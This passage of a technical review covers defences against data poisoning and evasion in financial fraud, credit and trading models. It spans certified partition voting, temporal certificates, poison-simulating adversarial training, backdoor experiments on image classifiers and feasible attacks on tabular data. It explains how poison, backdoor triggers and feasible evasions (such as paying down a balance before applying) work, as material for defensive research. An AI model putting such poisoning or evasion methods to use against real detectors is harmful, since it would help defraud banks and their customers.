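More generally, if the average error is at most $B$ and the targets make up a share $q$ of all cases, the error rate among the targets can be as high as $B/q$, capped at 100%. Here $B/q$ is 40, so the bound allows the detector to misclassify every target. To prove that it misclassifies no more than half of them, the bank would need a bound on the average error of 0.025% or lower.

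Frauds are also rare, which makes average error a poor measure even when no data is poisoned. If one transfer in a thousand is fraudulent, a detector that approves everything has an error rate of 0.1%. Weighting frauds more heavily in the loss would help with this problem, but not with poisoning that targets a few chosen accounts.

The pairing holds for each record separately, so a low adversarial loss on a poisoned record guarantees a low loss on its clean original. But the target is usually a future case, such as next month's transfer, and has no paired record in the training data.

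### One edit, many changed inputs

The budget applies to the model's inputs, which are often engineered features. Suppose a customer made eight transfers of €100 in a month, and an intruder changes one of them to €180. The customer's average rises from €100 to €110, the total from €800 to €880 and the largest transfer from €100 to €180. Every later record whose features use that month's transfers changes too.

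The bound holds only if the budget for each engineered feature covers the largest shift that an edit to the raw data could cause. A box with these budgets will contain impossible combinations of features, such as a higher average with a lower total for the same eight transfers. Training against these combinations loosens the bound and may reduce accuracy for no benefit.

Overlapping time windows also copy one edit into several training examples, as with the planted order described earlier. *Privacy Amplification by Structured Subsampling for Deep Differentially Private Time Series Forecasting* (Schuchardt, Dalirrooyfard and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in general, one time step can appear in as many windows as a window has steps, including the steps to forecast. The paper is about how much a trained model reveals about one event, but the same count applies to poisoning.

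A model that reads 60 days of prices and forecasts the next five gets 936 training windows from a 1,000-day history, and one edited day can appear in 65 of them. If the edit exceeds the budget, the share $r$ in the extended bound is 7%, although the intruder changed only 0.1% of the days. Fifteen such edits spaced 65 days apart would reach every window, so the bound would no longer guarantee anything.

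### Separate partitions and a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, offer a guarantee for each individual prediction. They call it a *certificate*: a number of changes to the training data that the prediction provably withstands. The method works as follows:

1. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns a record into a number, assigns each record to one of $k$ partitions. The assignment depends on that record alone.
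2. The defender trains a separate model on each partition.
3. For a new case, the $k$ models vote and the most popular answer wins.

Adding or removing one record changes one partition, and so at most one vote. If that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, the lead shrinks by two. The certificate is therefore half the winner's lead, rounded down. If the runner-up would win a tie, one vote is subtracted from the lead before halving.

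Suppose 41 of 50 models classify a transfer as fraud and 9 as legitimate, and a tie would count as legitimate. The certificate is $(41-9-1)/2$, rounded down to 15. Adding or removing up to 15 training records therefore cannot change the classification, whatever the records contain and however they are labelled. Levine and Feizi count an altered or relabelled record as two changes, one removal and one addition, so the guarantee covers up to seven such records.

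This is much better suited than a bound on the average to a fraudster who adds a few transfers, because five false records can change at most five votes. The method also works with any type of model whose training is deterministic, so a bank could use it with tree ensembles, for which gradient-based adversarial training doesn't work.

Random forests look similar but lack this certificate. They usually train each tree on a random sample of the records, and the samples overlap, so one poisoned record can affect many trees. Other researchers have derived guarantees for overlapping samples, but these hold only with a certain probability.

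The certificate guarantees only that poison within the limit didn't change the answer, which may still be wrong. It also assumes a fixed input, so it gives no protection against evasion. If an accepted fraud raises the customer's average spending, it changes the input to all 50 models, and the certificate doesn't account for that. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the certificate covers backdoors as long as the trigger doesn't already fool models trained without poisoned data.

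Preprocessing can break the guarantee without anyone noticing. If a bank standardises every partition with the average of the whole dataset, one extreme record affects all the models. Levine and Feizi found a minor error of this kind in earlier code they had built on, and corrected it by calculating the constants separately for each partition.

A bank could also put all of a customer's records in the same partition instead of assigning each record separately. By the same argument, a hijacked account could then change only one vote, however many transfers the thief sent from it. This works only if the features of one customer's records don't depend on other customers' data.

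### The price of a certificate

Each model learns from a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on image datasets. They didn't attack the models, because the certificates follow from counting votes.

| Training data | Models | Added or removed records that half of test predictions withstand | Clean accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% | 76.97% |
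| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% | 49.54% |
| 50,000 small photographs | 50 | 9 | 70.16% | 56.39% |
| 50,000 small photographs | 250 | 5 | 55.65% | 35.17% |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 20 | 89.20% | 73.94% |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 100 | 4 | 55.90% | 35.64% |

A certificate cannot exceed half the number of models, so more models allow larger certificates. But on the photographs, increasing the number of models from 50 to 250 reduced the accuracy and the certificate, because the individual models became too weak for their predictions to agree.

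Fraud detection could be harder still, because if one in a thousand of the 470,950 bank transfers were fraudulent, each of 50 partitions would contain only about nine frauds. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, partitioning and voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible robustness, provided that the models learn from as little data as possible.

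Levine and Feizi get far better results when only the labels are in doubt. All the models can share features learned from the full set of unlabelled records, and only the labels are split into separate partitions. With 1,000 models on the photographs, half of the predictions withstood 392 false labels, and accuracy was 89.02%. This method would suit a bank worried about false complaints or a dishonest employee, but not one worried about a fraudster's fake transfers, because it assumes that the records themselves are genuine.

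Return forecasts are numbers, so a majority vote doesn't apply directly. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) uses the median forecast instead. Suppose 51 models each train on a separate partition of the data, and 40 forecast a rise while 11 forecast a fall. The median is then a rise, and at least 15 models would have to switch to reverse it, so adding or removing 14 records can't do so. A trading firm would still have to accept that each model learns from only about 2% of an already noisy history, and it would have to keep overlapping windows in the same partition.

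A defender can also divide the data by column. In *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* (2023), each model uses only some of the features, and the certificate counts altered features instead of altered records. If a data vendor supplies three of a lender's 200 columns, an attacker who breaks into the vendor can affect only the models that use those columns. The lender would have to keep engineered features in the same group as the raw features used to compute them, or the altered data would reach other models.

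### Counting months instead of records

A certificate that covers 15 poisoned records does little against an attacker who can send thousands. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi (2023) limit the attacker's time instead. They assume an attacker can create any number of records but can't backdate them. The *duration* of an attack is the time from the earliest poisoned record to the latest, and its *earliness* is the time from the earliest poisoned record to the end of data collection.

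Under their defence, the firm trains one new model each month on the latest $n$ months of data, and the $k$ most recent models vote. An attack that began within the last $\tau$ months can affect only the $\tau$ newest models, whatever the value of $n$. An attack that lasted $\tau$ months but may have happened at any time can affect $\tau+n-1$ models, because each month's data goes into $n$ of them.

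Overlap between the models' training data lets an attack affect many more votes. With 24 models that each train on one month of data, a three-month attack can affect three votes. If each model trains on twelve months, the same attack can affect 14 of the 24, and even a unanimous vote has no certificate against it.

Engineered features create further overlap. If the records contain three-month averages, a false transfer in March affects records dated March, April and May. A model trained on one month of such records draws on three months of transfers, so the firm should calculate its certificate with $n=3$. In credit scoring, a loan application from January may get its label a year later, and someone could corrupt the label then, so the record should carry the later date.

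Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 news headlines from 2012 to 2017, which the models sorted into 41 categories. Again, they did not run an actual attack. With 24 models, each trained on one month of data, a sizeable share of predictions would provably withstand attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted up to 6 to 9 months. The vote was only slightly less accurate than a single model trained on the latest month, which scored 54.09%.

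The method adds little training for a firm that already retrains every month, because the firm trains one model at a time and keeps the old ones. Running 24 models for each prediction takes more computation, though they can share most of their layers. The greater risk in finance is that older models go out of date. In the headline data, training on the latest twelve months instead of only the latest month cut accuracy on world news from 59% to 26%, but raised it on college news from 42% to 57%. A bank would have to find out whether its fraud data are more like the world news or the college news. The guarantee also does not cover a thief who spreads the transfers over two years.

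### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

Recent work tries to certify a single model trained in the ordinary way. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) calculate, at every training step, the lowest and highest value each parameter could reach if an attacker had poisoned up to a chosen number of records. If every combination of parameters within the final ranges gives the same prediction, no poisoning within that limit could have changed it.

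The simplest version typically adds less than a twofold overhead to training time. But it assumes the worst poison for each parameter separately. A single poisoned dataset is unlikely to be the worst for every parameter, so the method probably overestimates the effect of poisoning, and the overestimate grows with each training step. Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often required larger batches or fewer passes through the data. The bounds are tighter for regression and two-class problems, such as default prediction and fraud detection, than for problems with many classes.

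Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, calculate the worst case without overestimating it. They write the poisoning, every training step and the final prediction as one optimisation problem, whose solution is the most damaging poison the rules allow. If this poison leaves the prediction unchanged, the prediction is safe. Otherwise, the solver has found an attack that works.

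So far they have achieved this for small linear models, and the guarantee holds for one random seed and one order of the training records. Linear models are common in credit scoring, but computing time can grow very quickly with the size of the problem, so a lender's dataset may be far too large for the solver. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using $f$-Divergences* (2026) addresses backdoors.

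Models that are repeatedly retrained remain hard to defend, because a thief can see whether each fraudulent transfer succeeds before sending the next. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose and Lessard (2025) observe that most research on certificates assumes an attacker who corrupts the dataset once, before training starts, and that attackers who react to the learning process can be much more powerful. They derive bounds on the damage these attackers can do and use these bounds to design more robust learning algorithms.

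A feedback loop also makes it harder to count the poisoned records. One accepted fraud changes the next detector, which may then mislabel other customers' transfers. For a partition vote, each wrong label counts as two more changes, even though the thief never touched those transfers. The bank can rule out such mislabelling only for transfers whose own votes were certified at the time.

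## Image-classification experiments on adversarial training against poisoning

Most financial studies of adversarial training test it only against evasion, so the most detailed evidence on poisoning comes from image classifiers. Researchers used images to develop training that simulates poisoning, and Paladini and colleagues later adapted the idea to bank transfers.

Most of the experiments use CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes of 5,000. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255, so a perturbation budget of 8 means no pixel may change by more than 8 levels. For targeted poisoning, an attack's *success rate* is the share of trials in which the model gives one chosen photograph the attacker's label. For backdoors, it is the share of test images with the trigger to which the model gives the attacker's label.

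### Training against simulated poison

Geiping and colleagues' defence splits every batch into stand-in poisons and stand-in targets, attacks the model with the poisons, and then trains it on both with their original labels. In the settings they used most, the defence draws 128 images and makes each one a poison with probability 0.75, which gives about 96 poisons and 32 targets. During the attack, it gives all the targets the same false label, which is the most common label among the poisons. It then restores the original labels, which are correct only if nobody has tampered with the dataset's labels.

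To alter the poisons, the main version uses an attack called *gradient matching*. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters for the targets with their false label, and $g_p$ the same gradient for the poisons with their own labels. The attack changes the poisons to minimise

$$1-\frac{g_t\cdot g_p}{\lVert g_t\rVert\,\lVert g_p\rVert}.$$

This is zero when the two gradients point in the same direction. A training step that reduces the loss on the poisons then also makes the false label more likely for the targets. The attacker doesn't have to retrain the model to judge each candidate poison. A real attacker computes the gradients on a substitute model and takes about 250 steps. The defender has the actual model, so Geiping and colleagues used five steps to save time.

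For the logistic fraud detector worked through earlier, both gradients are multiples of the records' features, with a 1 appended for the constant. A record labelled legitimate therefore matches a fraudulent target best when it copies the target exactly. Someone poisoning images has to hide the poison in small changes instead, because a copied photograph of a cat labelled "dog" would look wrong. A thief whose transfer gets past the detector obtains an exact copy, falsely labelled legitimate, without any optimisation.

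### Success rates and clean accuracy

Geiping and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR10 with ResNet-18, a common convolutional network. The attackers could usually change 1% of the training images by up to 16 brightness levels. For the results in the table, the defender simulated the same attack the real attacker used.

| Attack | What the victim retrains | Success, undefended | Success, defended | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, defended |
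|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | Whole model, from scratch | 90% | 0% | 92.0% | 88.3% |
| MetaPoison | Whole model, from scratch | 69.5% | 10% | 86.1% | 81.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Whole pretrained model | 80% | 0% | 91.9% | 88.5% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer only | 100% | 10% | 92.0% | 88.6% |
| Hidden Trigger Backdoor | Last layer only | 55.6% | 24.8% | 86.1% | 86.4% |

MetaPoison simulates several steps of the victim's training. Bullseye Polytope surrounds the target with poisoned images in the model's internal representation. The hidden-trigger attack plants a backdoor without showing the trigger in the training images. All the other attacks use targeted poisoning.

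A defender won't know which attack to simulate, so Geiping and colleagues also trained models against gradient matching and tested them on the other attacks. The attacks' success rate was 8.3% or lower for both Bullseye Polytope tests and the hidden trigger, and 10% for MetaPoison. The defence did worst against Convex Polytope, an older attack whose success rate fell from 90% to 40%.

Most of these figures come from 20 trials, so an attack with no recorded successes may still work some of the time. An attack with a true success rate of 14% would fail in all 20 trials about 5% of the time.

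Geiping and colleagues adapted the attacks to the defence where possible. The most effective approach was to train the substitute model with the same defence and settings, then craft poison on it. The MetaPoison test was easier for the defence because it used ready-made, unadapted poison. They designed the adaptive attacks themselves, and other researchers may find stronger ones.

The defence against gradient matching raised the clean error rate from 8.0% to 11.7%. Training took 4 hours 14 minutes instead of 16 minutes.

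### Comparison with other defences

The same paper tested standard adversarial training against Bullseye Polytope, a targeted poisoning attack, on models whose last layer the victim retrained. Adversarial training with a budget of 8 cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 5%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 92.0% to 77.8%. Doubling the budget lowered clean accuracy to 59.0% without reducing the attack's success rate further.

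Poison-simulating training held the attack's success rate to 10% and kept accuracy at 88.6%, but only when three-quarters of each batch served as poison. The attack succeeded 70% of the time when the share was half, and 90% when it was a quarter. A defender would struggle to choose the right share. Targeted poisoning leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged, so a share too small to stop the attack would look better than an adequate one on every test the defender can run.

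Two filters, *spectral signatures* and *activation clustering*, did better than both. Before the final training, they remove images that produce unusual activity inside the network. Each stopped every attack, with accuracy of 92.1% and 91.3% respectively. The test suited them because the attack places many poisoned images close together around the target. Geiping and colleagues also gave the spectral filter the number of poisoned images, which a real defender wouldn't know. When they trained models from scratch against gradient matching, their own defence gave much stronger protection than the filters.

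To plant a visible backdoor, the attacker pasted a 4×4-pixel patch onto 5% of the training images. Searching for the most harmful patch during training took six hours and barely reduced the attack's success rate, from 69.9% to 62.7% for a patch of random noise and not at all for a small logo. CutMix, an existing data-augmentation technique that pastes in pieces of other training images, reduced it to about 26% for both patches without lengthening training and with almost no loss of accuracy. The worst-case search central to adversarial training was therefore unnecessary here, and even harmful.

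### Does resistance to evasion make backdoors easier to plant?

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) reported in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* that standard adversarial training made networks more vulnerable to backdoors. They placed a small sticker on some training images of one class and left the labels correct. They then trained two copies of each network on the poisoned data, one normally and one with adversarial training against PGD attacks, and measured how often the sticker made the network predict that class.

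| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Backdoor success, ordinary training | Backdoor success, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.1% | 98.8% | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR10 | 90.0% | 79.3% | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 72.4% | 55.5% | 3.9% | 65.4% |

The effect was strongest when little of the data was poisoned. With 1% poisoned data on CIFAR10, the attack's success rate rose from 15.2% to 88.9%. A one-pixel trigger succeeded 69.8% of the time against the adversarially trained network.

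Weng and colleagues attribute the result to the features each network relies on. Ordinary training picks up many faint patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can destroy. Adversarial training makes these patterns useless, so the network depends more on features that survive perturbation, such as a sticker that always appears with the same label.

They also found that spectral signatures and activation clustering missed many more poisoned images when the network was adversarially trained. That comparison is hard to interpret because the ordinary networks were trained on poisoned images with false labels, and the adversarially trained ones on poisoned images with correct labels. The drop in detection could come from the labels, the training or both.

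The paper's NeurIPS meta-reviewer (2020) questioned whether "trade-off" was the best description and suggested the narrower claim that robust models rely on different features and so tend to pick up triggers that always appear with one class.

In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022), Gao, Wu and colleagues replied that the result depends on the type and size of the perturbations used in training. They compared the usual changes in pixel brightness with *spatial* perturbations, which move pixels slightly. The table gives their results on CIFAR10.

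| Trigger | Perturbations used in training | Clean accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 patch | None | 94.8% | 100% |
| 3×3 patch | Brightness, up to 12 levels | About 80% | 100% |
| 3×3 patch | Brightness, up to 16 levels | About 70% | Near 0% |
| 3×3 patch | Small spatial shifts | 84.2% | 3.0% |
| Faint picture over the whole image | None | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| Faint picture over the whole image | Brightness, up to 4 levels | 87.2% | 4.6% |

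Small brightness changes can obscure a faint picture but not a black-and-white patch. Spatial shifts distort the patch, but when Gao and colleagues used them alone against the faint picture, the attack still succeeded about 80% of the time. Searching for the worst perturbation also mattered, because with random shifts that reduced accuracy by about as much, the patch backdoor still succeeded 45% of the time.

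These findings limit Weng and colleagues' claim but don't refute it. Their CIFAR10 experiments used patches and a budget of 8, and Gao and colleagues also saw patch backdoors get stronger as the budget grew towards 12. But Weng and colleagues found the same effect with watermark triggers, whose success rate on ImageNet rose from 13.4% to 46.8%. A watermark is presumably more like a faint picture than a patch, so trigger shape may not be the full explanation.

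A defender doesn't know the trigger's shape, so Gao and colleagues combined both kinds of perturbation. Across seven backdoor attacks on CIFAR10, the combined method cut the attacks' average success rate from 97.2% to 2.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR100, which has 100 classes, accuracy fell from 75.9% to 56.2%.

In the 2023 journal version of the paper, Gao and colleagues report that the combined method no longer fully removed a patch backdoor when the attacker poisoned 5% or 10% of the data. They also found that CutMix weakened backdoors planted with correctly labelled images but did poorly against those planted with falsely labelled ones. The false-label case is closer to what happens when a bank records frauds it accepted as legitimate.

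Gao and colleagues' adaptive attack succeeded less than 3% of the time against an adversarially trained network. This was a weak test, because even against an ordinary network the same attack succeeded only 25% of the time with a budget of 8 and 49% with a budget of 16. They suspect that the attacker's optimisation problem was too hard to solve well, so a better attack might succeed.

Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, report near-perfect removal of image backdoors with negligible loss of accuracy. Their work follows a line of defences that try to separate poisoned from clean examples during training, based on the observation that models learn poisoned examples more easily. Gao and colleagues found an early defence of this kind erratic, with attack success rates ranging from 0% to 98.8% on CIFAR10. If independent tests confirm the 2026 result, it will be hard to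 justify losing 13 points of accuracy to remove a backdoor through adversarial training. The newer approach may not help a bank against targeted poisoning, because a fraud that imitates its victim's habits has no trigger to make it easy to learn.

### Poison made for adversarially trained models

Researchers' views on indiscriminate poisoning changed in a similar way. By 2022 many thought that standard adversarial training largely solved the problem if the perturbations were small. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) describes it as an effective counter that can bring accuracy close to that of a model trained on clean data. Its known drawback was that it reduced accuracy even without poison. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) notes that it lowers one network's accuracy on clean ImageNet data from 76.1% to 47.9%.

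Most early attacks targeted ordinary training. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) introduced poison designed to make adversarial training ineffective. In *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) then challenged the consensus that a defender is safe when the training budget is at least as large as the poisoner's. With both budgets at 8 on CIFAR10, their poison lowered the adversarially trained model's accuracy by 13.31 points. They calculate that this is seven times the effect of earlier attacks and equivalent to discarding 83% of the training data.

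Their method produces what they call *entangled features*, which make the images less useful for training whether or not the defender uses adversarial training. This doesn't contradict the bound proved by Tao and colleagues, which becomes too loose to be useful when the poison makes the classes harder to tell apart.

Poisoned data can also weaken the resistance to evasion that adversarial training is supposed to provide. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao et al., 2022) proves, for a simple statistical model, that slight perturbations to the training data can make adversarial training with a conventional budget fail to provide robustness at test time. This would matter in a retraining loop, where a detector keeps poison out largely by being hard to evade.

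*Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023) differs from these studies by testing poison that targets a particular image and is designed specifically for adversarially trained models. The attacker can control the model's output on that image by imperceptibly altering a small fraction of the training images, without false labels. The 5% success rate that Geiping and colleagues measured for standard adversarial training therefore applies to only one attack, and a poisoner who prepares for the defence may do better.

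### What carries over to financial models

The finding most likely to carry over to finance is that protection depends on how well the simulated perturbations match the poison. If the thief's transfers all end in 37 cents and the defender's budget lets amounts vary by a euro, few of the altered training records will still end that way, and the model will have difficulty learning the trigger. If the trigger is instead an unusual combination of payment type and recipient country, small changes to the amount leave it intact. Weng and colleagues' account implies that the model might even rely on the trigger more.

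Gradient matching needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, and then the derivative of that gradient with respect to the inputs. Both can be computed for an LSTM or a transformer, but not for a tree ensemble. A bank that uses XGBoost could craft poisoned data using a neural network and train its trees on that data, but it would lose the advantage of crafting the poison against the model it actually uses. CutMix needs no gradients, but its nearest equivalent for tables would copy a few columns from one customer's record into another's, which could easily produce a customer whose average payment exceeds their largest payment.

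Images also have a natural perturbation size. A change of eight brightness levels means the same thing for every pixel and leaves the picture recognisable to people. No single perturbation size suits the amount of a transfer, the hour of the day and a count of past payments. Spatial shifts work on images because neighbouring pixels are related, whereas the order of columns in a credit file is arbitrary. A defender could instead shift or stretch a price series slightly in time.

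Class balance matters because poison-simulating training uses the most common label among the stand-in poisons as its false label. On CIFAR10, only about a tenth of the targets already have that label. If one transfer in a thousand is fraudulent, the most common label is almost always "legitimate", which is already the true label of 99.9% of the targets. Nearly all the simulated attacks would therefore push legitimate transfers towards the label they already have. With 32 targets in a batch, only about one batch in 32 would include a fraudulent target. A bank would have to deliberately include frauds among the targets.

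The loss of accuracy may also matter more in finance. An image classifier is still useful after a fall of 3.7 points from 92%, but the order-book model described earlier would lose more than a quarter of its margin over guessing from the same fall.

Finally, CIFAR10 is a fixed dataset. In Geiping and colleagues' experiments, the attacker poisoned it once, the defender trained once, and the test photographs came from the same source as the training photographs. A fraud detector has to learn new customer habits at every update, while fraudsters react to the previous one. The extra training time would also recur with each update. If the defence multiplied a bank's training time by 16, as it did for gradient matching, a half-hour update would take eight hours.

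## Adversarial training for financial tables and its tests against evasion

Researchers have tested adversarial training on loan applications and card payments, but mostly against evasion. None of the experiments in this section involved poisoned training data. The results are still relevant to poisoning, because a fraudulent payment has to evade a bank's current detector before it can corrupt the data used to train the next detector.

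Most of the work of adapting the method to tables goes into replacing the box of allowed changes with feasible perturbations.

### From a box to feasible perturbations

The defender first identifies the columns that an attacker can't change. A *mask* $m$ has a 1 for each column the attacker can influence and a 0 for every other column. Multiplying each attack step by the mask, column by column, leaves the protected columns unchanged. A loan applicant can misstate their income, for example, but can't edit the repayment history that a credit bureau holds.

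Gradient-based attacks can give categories and whole numbers impossible values, which then need repair. Models usually receive a category as a group of columns, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others, so a gradient step can produce a card that is 0.9 Visa and 0.1 Mastercard. The usual repair sets the largest value in the group to 1 and the rest to 0. In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, an early study from Sony, Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) combined this repair with rounding whole numbers and setting negative amounts to zero. They attacked a model trained on 1,000 German loan applications. The repairs reduced the share of unrealistic values generated by one attack from 87% to zero, and the attack still got every application it tried past the model.

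The next step is to price each change. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, point out that distance means little in a table, since nobody can say whether switching from an Android phone to an iPhone is a small change. They limit the attacker's spending instead:

$$\max_{x'\in\mathcal{F}(x,y)} L(\theta,x',y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad c(x,x')\le\varepsilon.$$

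Here $\mathcal{F}(x,y)$ is the set of feasible versions of the record $x$, and $c(x,x')$ is the cost of turning $x$ into $x'$. Raising a value may cost more than lowering it. The defender doesn't need to know the exact costs, because a model that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one with higher costs.

Kireev and colleagues also consider an attacker who cares about profit. If a successful attack brings in $g$ and the attacker wants a profit of at least $\tau$, they will spend at most $g-\tau$. A thief who wants at least €50 in profit would spend up to €1,950 to disguise a €2,000 payment, but only €150 to disguise a €200 one. Training with a single budget for all records does not account for this difference, and the experiments showed that it can weaken a model against attackers who care more about some payments than others.

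Columns may also depend on each other. A loan's monthly instalment, for instance, follows from the amount $A$, the monthly interest rate $r$ and the number of months $t$:

$$\text{instalment}=\frac{A\,r(1+r)^t}{(1+r)^t-1}.$$

A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of about $332. If the attack lowers the loan to $9,000, the instalment has to fall to about $299. The defender therefore recalculates the dependent column after every attack step.

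Finally, the defender has to allow for the rarity of fraud. Giving more weight to errors on fraudulent payments stops the model from ignoring fraud. It also makes sense to alter only the fraudulent payments in training, since honest customers have no reason to make their payments look suspicious.

Because fraud is rare, fraud models often flag cases at scores far below 0.5. The standard software that Cartella and colleagues used was set to a threshold of 0.5, so it stopped each attack as soon as the score fell below that. None of the attacks succeeded, which would have made an undefended model look perfectly robust. Once they entered the model's real threshold, 0.192, all of the attacks succeeded.

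### A loan applicant's utilisation ratio

Suppose a lender's model uses an applicant's credit-card balance $b$ and credit limit $l$, both in thousands of euros, and the utilisation ratio $u=b/l$. It computes

$$z=4u+0.1b-0.1l-1$$

and rejects the application if $z$ is above zero. The applicant owes €4,500 on a limit of €10,000.

A box attack changes each of the three columns independently. If it can change the balance and the limit by €2,000 each and utilisation by ten percentage points, it produces the second row of this table.

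| Record | Balance | Limit | Recorded utilisation | Balance ÷ limit | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | €4,500 | €10,000 | 45% | 45% | 0.25 | Reject |
| Box attack | €2,500 | €12,000 | 35% | 21% | −0.55 | Accept |
| Feasible attack | €3,900 | €10,000 | 39% | 39% | −0.05 | Accept |

The box attack causes the model to make an error, but the record it produces is impossible because the utilisation doesn't match the balance and credit limit. A simple consistency check would catch it. The applicant also can't raise the limit at will.

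The applicant can, however, pay off €600 the day before applying. This lowers the balance and the utilisation together. On its own, the balance column contributes only 0.1 to the score per €1,000. A €1,000 payment also lowers utilisation by ten points, so its full effect is five times as large:

$$\frac{dz}{db}=\frac{\partial z}{\partial b}+\frac{1}{l}\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial u}=0.1+\frac{4}{10}=0.5.$$

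Standard adversarial training would keep the original label, such as "default", on the altered record. That is reasonable if the borrower got the €600 from a friend as a loan and would run up the balance again a week later. If they paid it out of savings, they may have become a slightly safer borrower, and training the model to ignore the payment could make it less accurate. Kireev and colleagues consider any affordable change that gets the attacker what they want to be a threat, even if it changes the true class.

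### FraudBench and the effect of the test method

A tester who ran only the box attack and discarded the impossible record would find no successful attack on this lender's model, and would miss the €600 payment. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, measured how much this matters on public financial datasets. (Two other projects share the name FraudBench.)

They attacked the same neural networks with a version of PGD for tabular data and enforced the rules in different ways. One method ignored the rules during the attack and discarded invalid records afterwards. Another repaired the record after every attack step. The strictest method also applied a mask, so that the attack changed only fields that a real attacker could change. The table shows the number of valid records whose predictions changed, averaged over three runs.

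| Dataset | Discard invalid records afterwards | Repair at every step | Repair at every step, with a mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club (loan defaults) | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS (online payments) | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov (simulated card payments) | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

On the Lending Club data, feasible changes alter the model's predictions for more than a tenth of the roughly 26,800 test loans. The unconstrained attack rarely found these changes because almost every record it produced broke the instalment formula or another rule. Discarding those invalid records afterwards therefore makes the model look almost immune.

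The mask raises the Lending Club count, although it gives the attacker fewer fields to change. The reported rates imply that about 2,830 predictions changed either way, but without the mask about a quarter of those records were invalid, presumably because the attack also altered columns whose rules the repair didn't cover.

On IEEE-CIS, the mask removes nearly all the successful attacks. Zeng and colleagues explain that the FraudBench model for this dataset relies mostly on columns that a fraudster can't change.

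The payment counts may be too low, because the budget lets each column the model sees change by at most 0.1. The column for the original category therefore stays at 0.9 or above and the others at 0.1 or below, so the repair always restores the original category. This means the simulated thief can never switch from a Visa card to a Mastercard, though a real thief easily could. A budget based on costs would avoid this problem.

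The choice of test can change which model looks safest. FraudBench scores models by the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), which measures how well they rank the rare class above the rest. Under an unconstrained black-box attack on IEEE-CIS, the neural network scored 0.109 and XGBoost 0.037. With invalid records removed, XGBoost led by 0.548 to 0.432. The second ranking may mostly show which model does better on clean data, since the neural network scored almost the same, 0.433, without an attack. XGBoost has no result under the masked attack, a serious gap because tree models are so common in fraud detection.

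A model's score also depends on the attack used to test it. On a dataset of anonymised card payments, XGBoost scored 0.774 against one black-box attack and 0.002 against another.

Of the defences that Zeng and colleagues tested on neural networks, adversarial training worked best on the three datasets with rules. Under the masked attack, it raised the score from 0.105 to 0.316 on Lending Club, from 0.412 to 0.453 on IEEE-CIS and from 0.501 to 0.577 on Sparkov. A random ranking of the Lending Club loans would score about 0.20, so the undefended model did worse than chance under attack. Adversarial training didn't help on the anonymised card payments, which had no rules to enforce.

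The defender trained against the same type of attack, with the same budget, as in the test, so a different attack might do more damage. The attack budget also doesn't translate directly into money.

### Carrying an attack into engineered features

FraudBench changes the columns the model sees, but a fraudster controls only the raw features. Suppose a detector uses the number of payments on a card in the past 24 hours. To raise that count from five to twelve, the fraudster would have to move seven other payments into the window, which would change the counts for those payments too. An attack that only overwrites the five with a twelve may produce a payment history that could not have happened.

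Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, therefore attack the raw payment and work out what happens to the engineered features. Most of them worked at Feedzai, a company that builds fraud-detection systems. Their training loop has five steps:

1. Train a model on clean data. They used LightGBM, which builds boosted trees much as XGBoost does.
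2. Take some of the known frauds and search for changes to their raw features that lower the fraud score most, within a cost limit.
3. Update the engineered features to match.
4. Put the altered frauds into the training data, still labelled as fraud, and train the model further.
5. Attack a separate validation set and repeat the process until the model stops improving.

Some updates in step 3 are exact. If the payments on a card in the last hour total €1,200, including the current payment of €100, cutting that payment to €50 makes the total €1,150. Moving a payment to another time is harder, because the window then covers different payments. For large groups, such as all payments to one shop in a month, Melo and colleagues look up the average for the new hour. For small groups, such as the payments on one card, they use a second model to predict the new value. They dropped the engineered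 features that this model predicted badly and found no significant loss of performance.

They interviewed fraud experts to set the costs, which add up to 100 if an attacker makes every change to the fullest extent.

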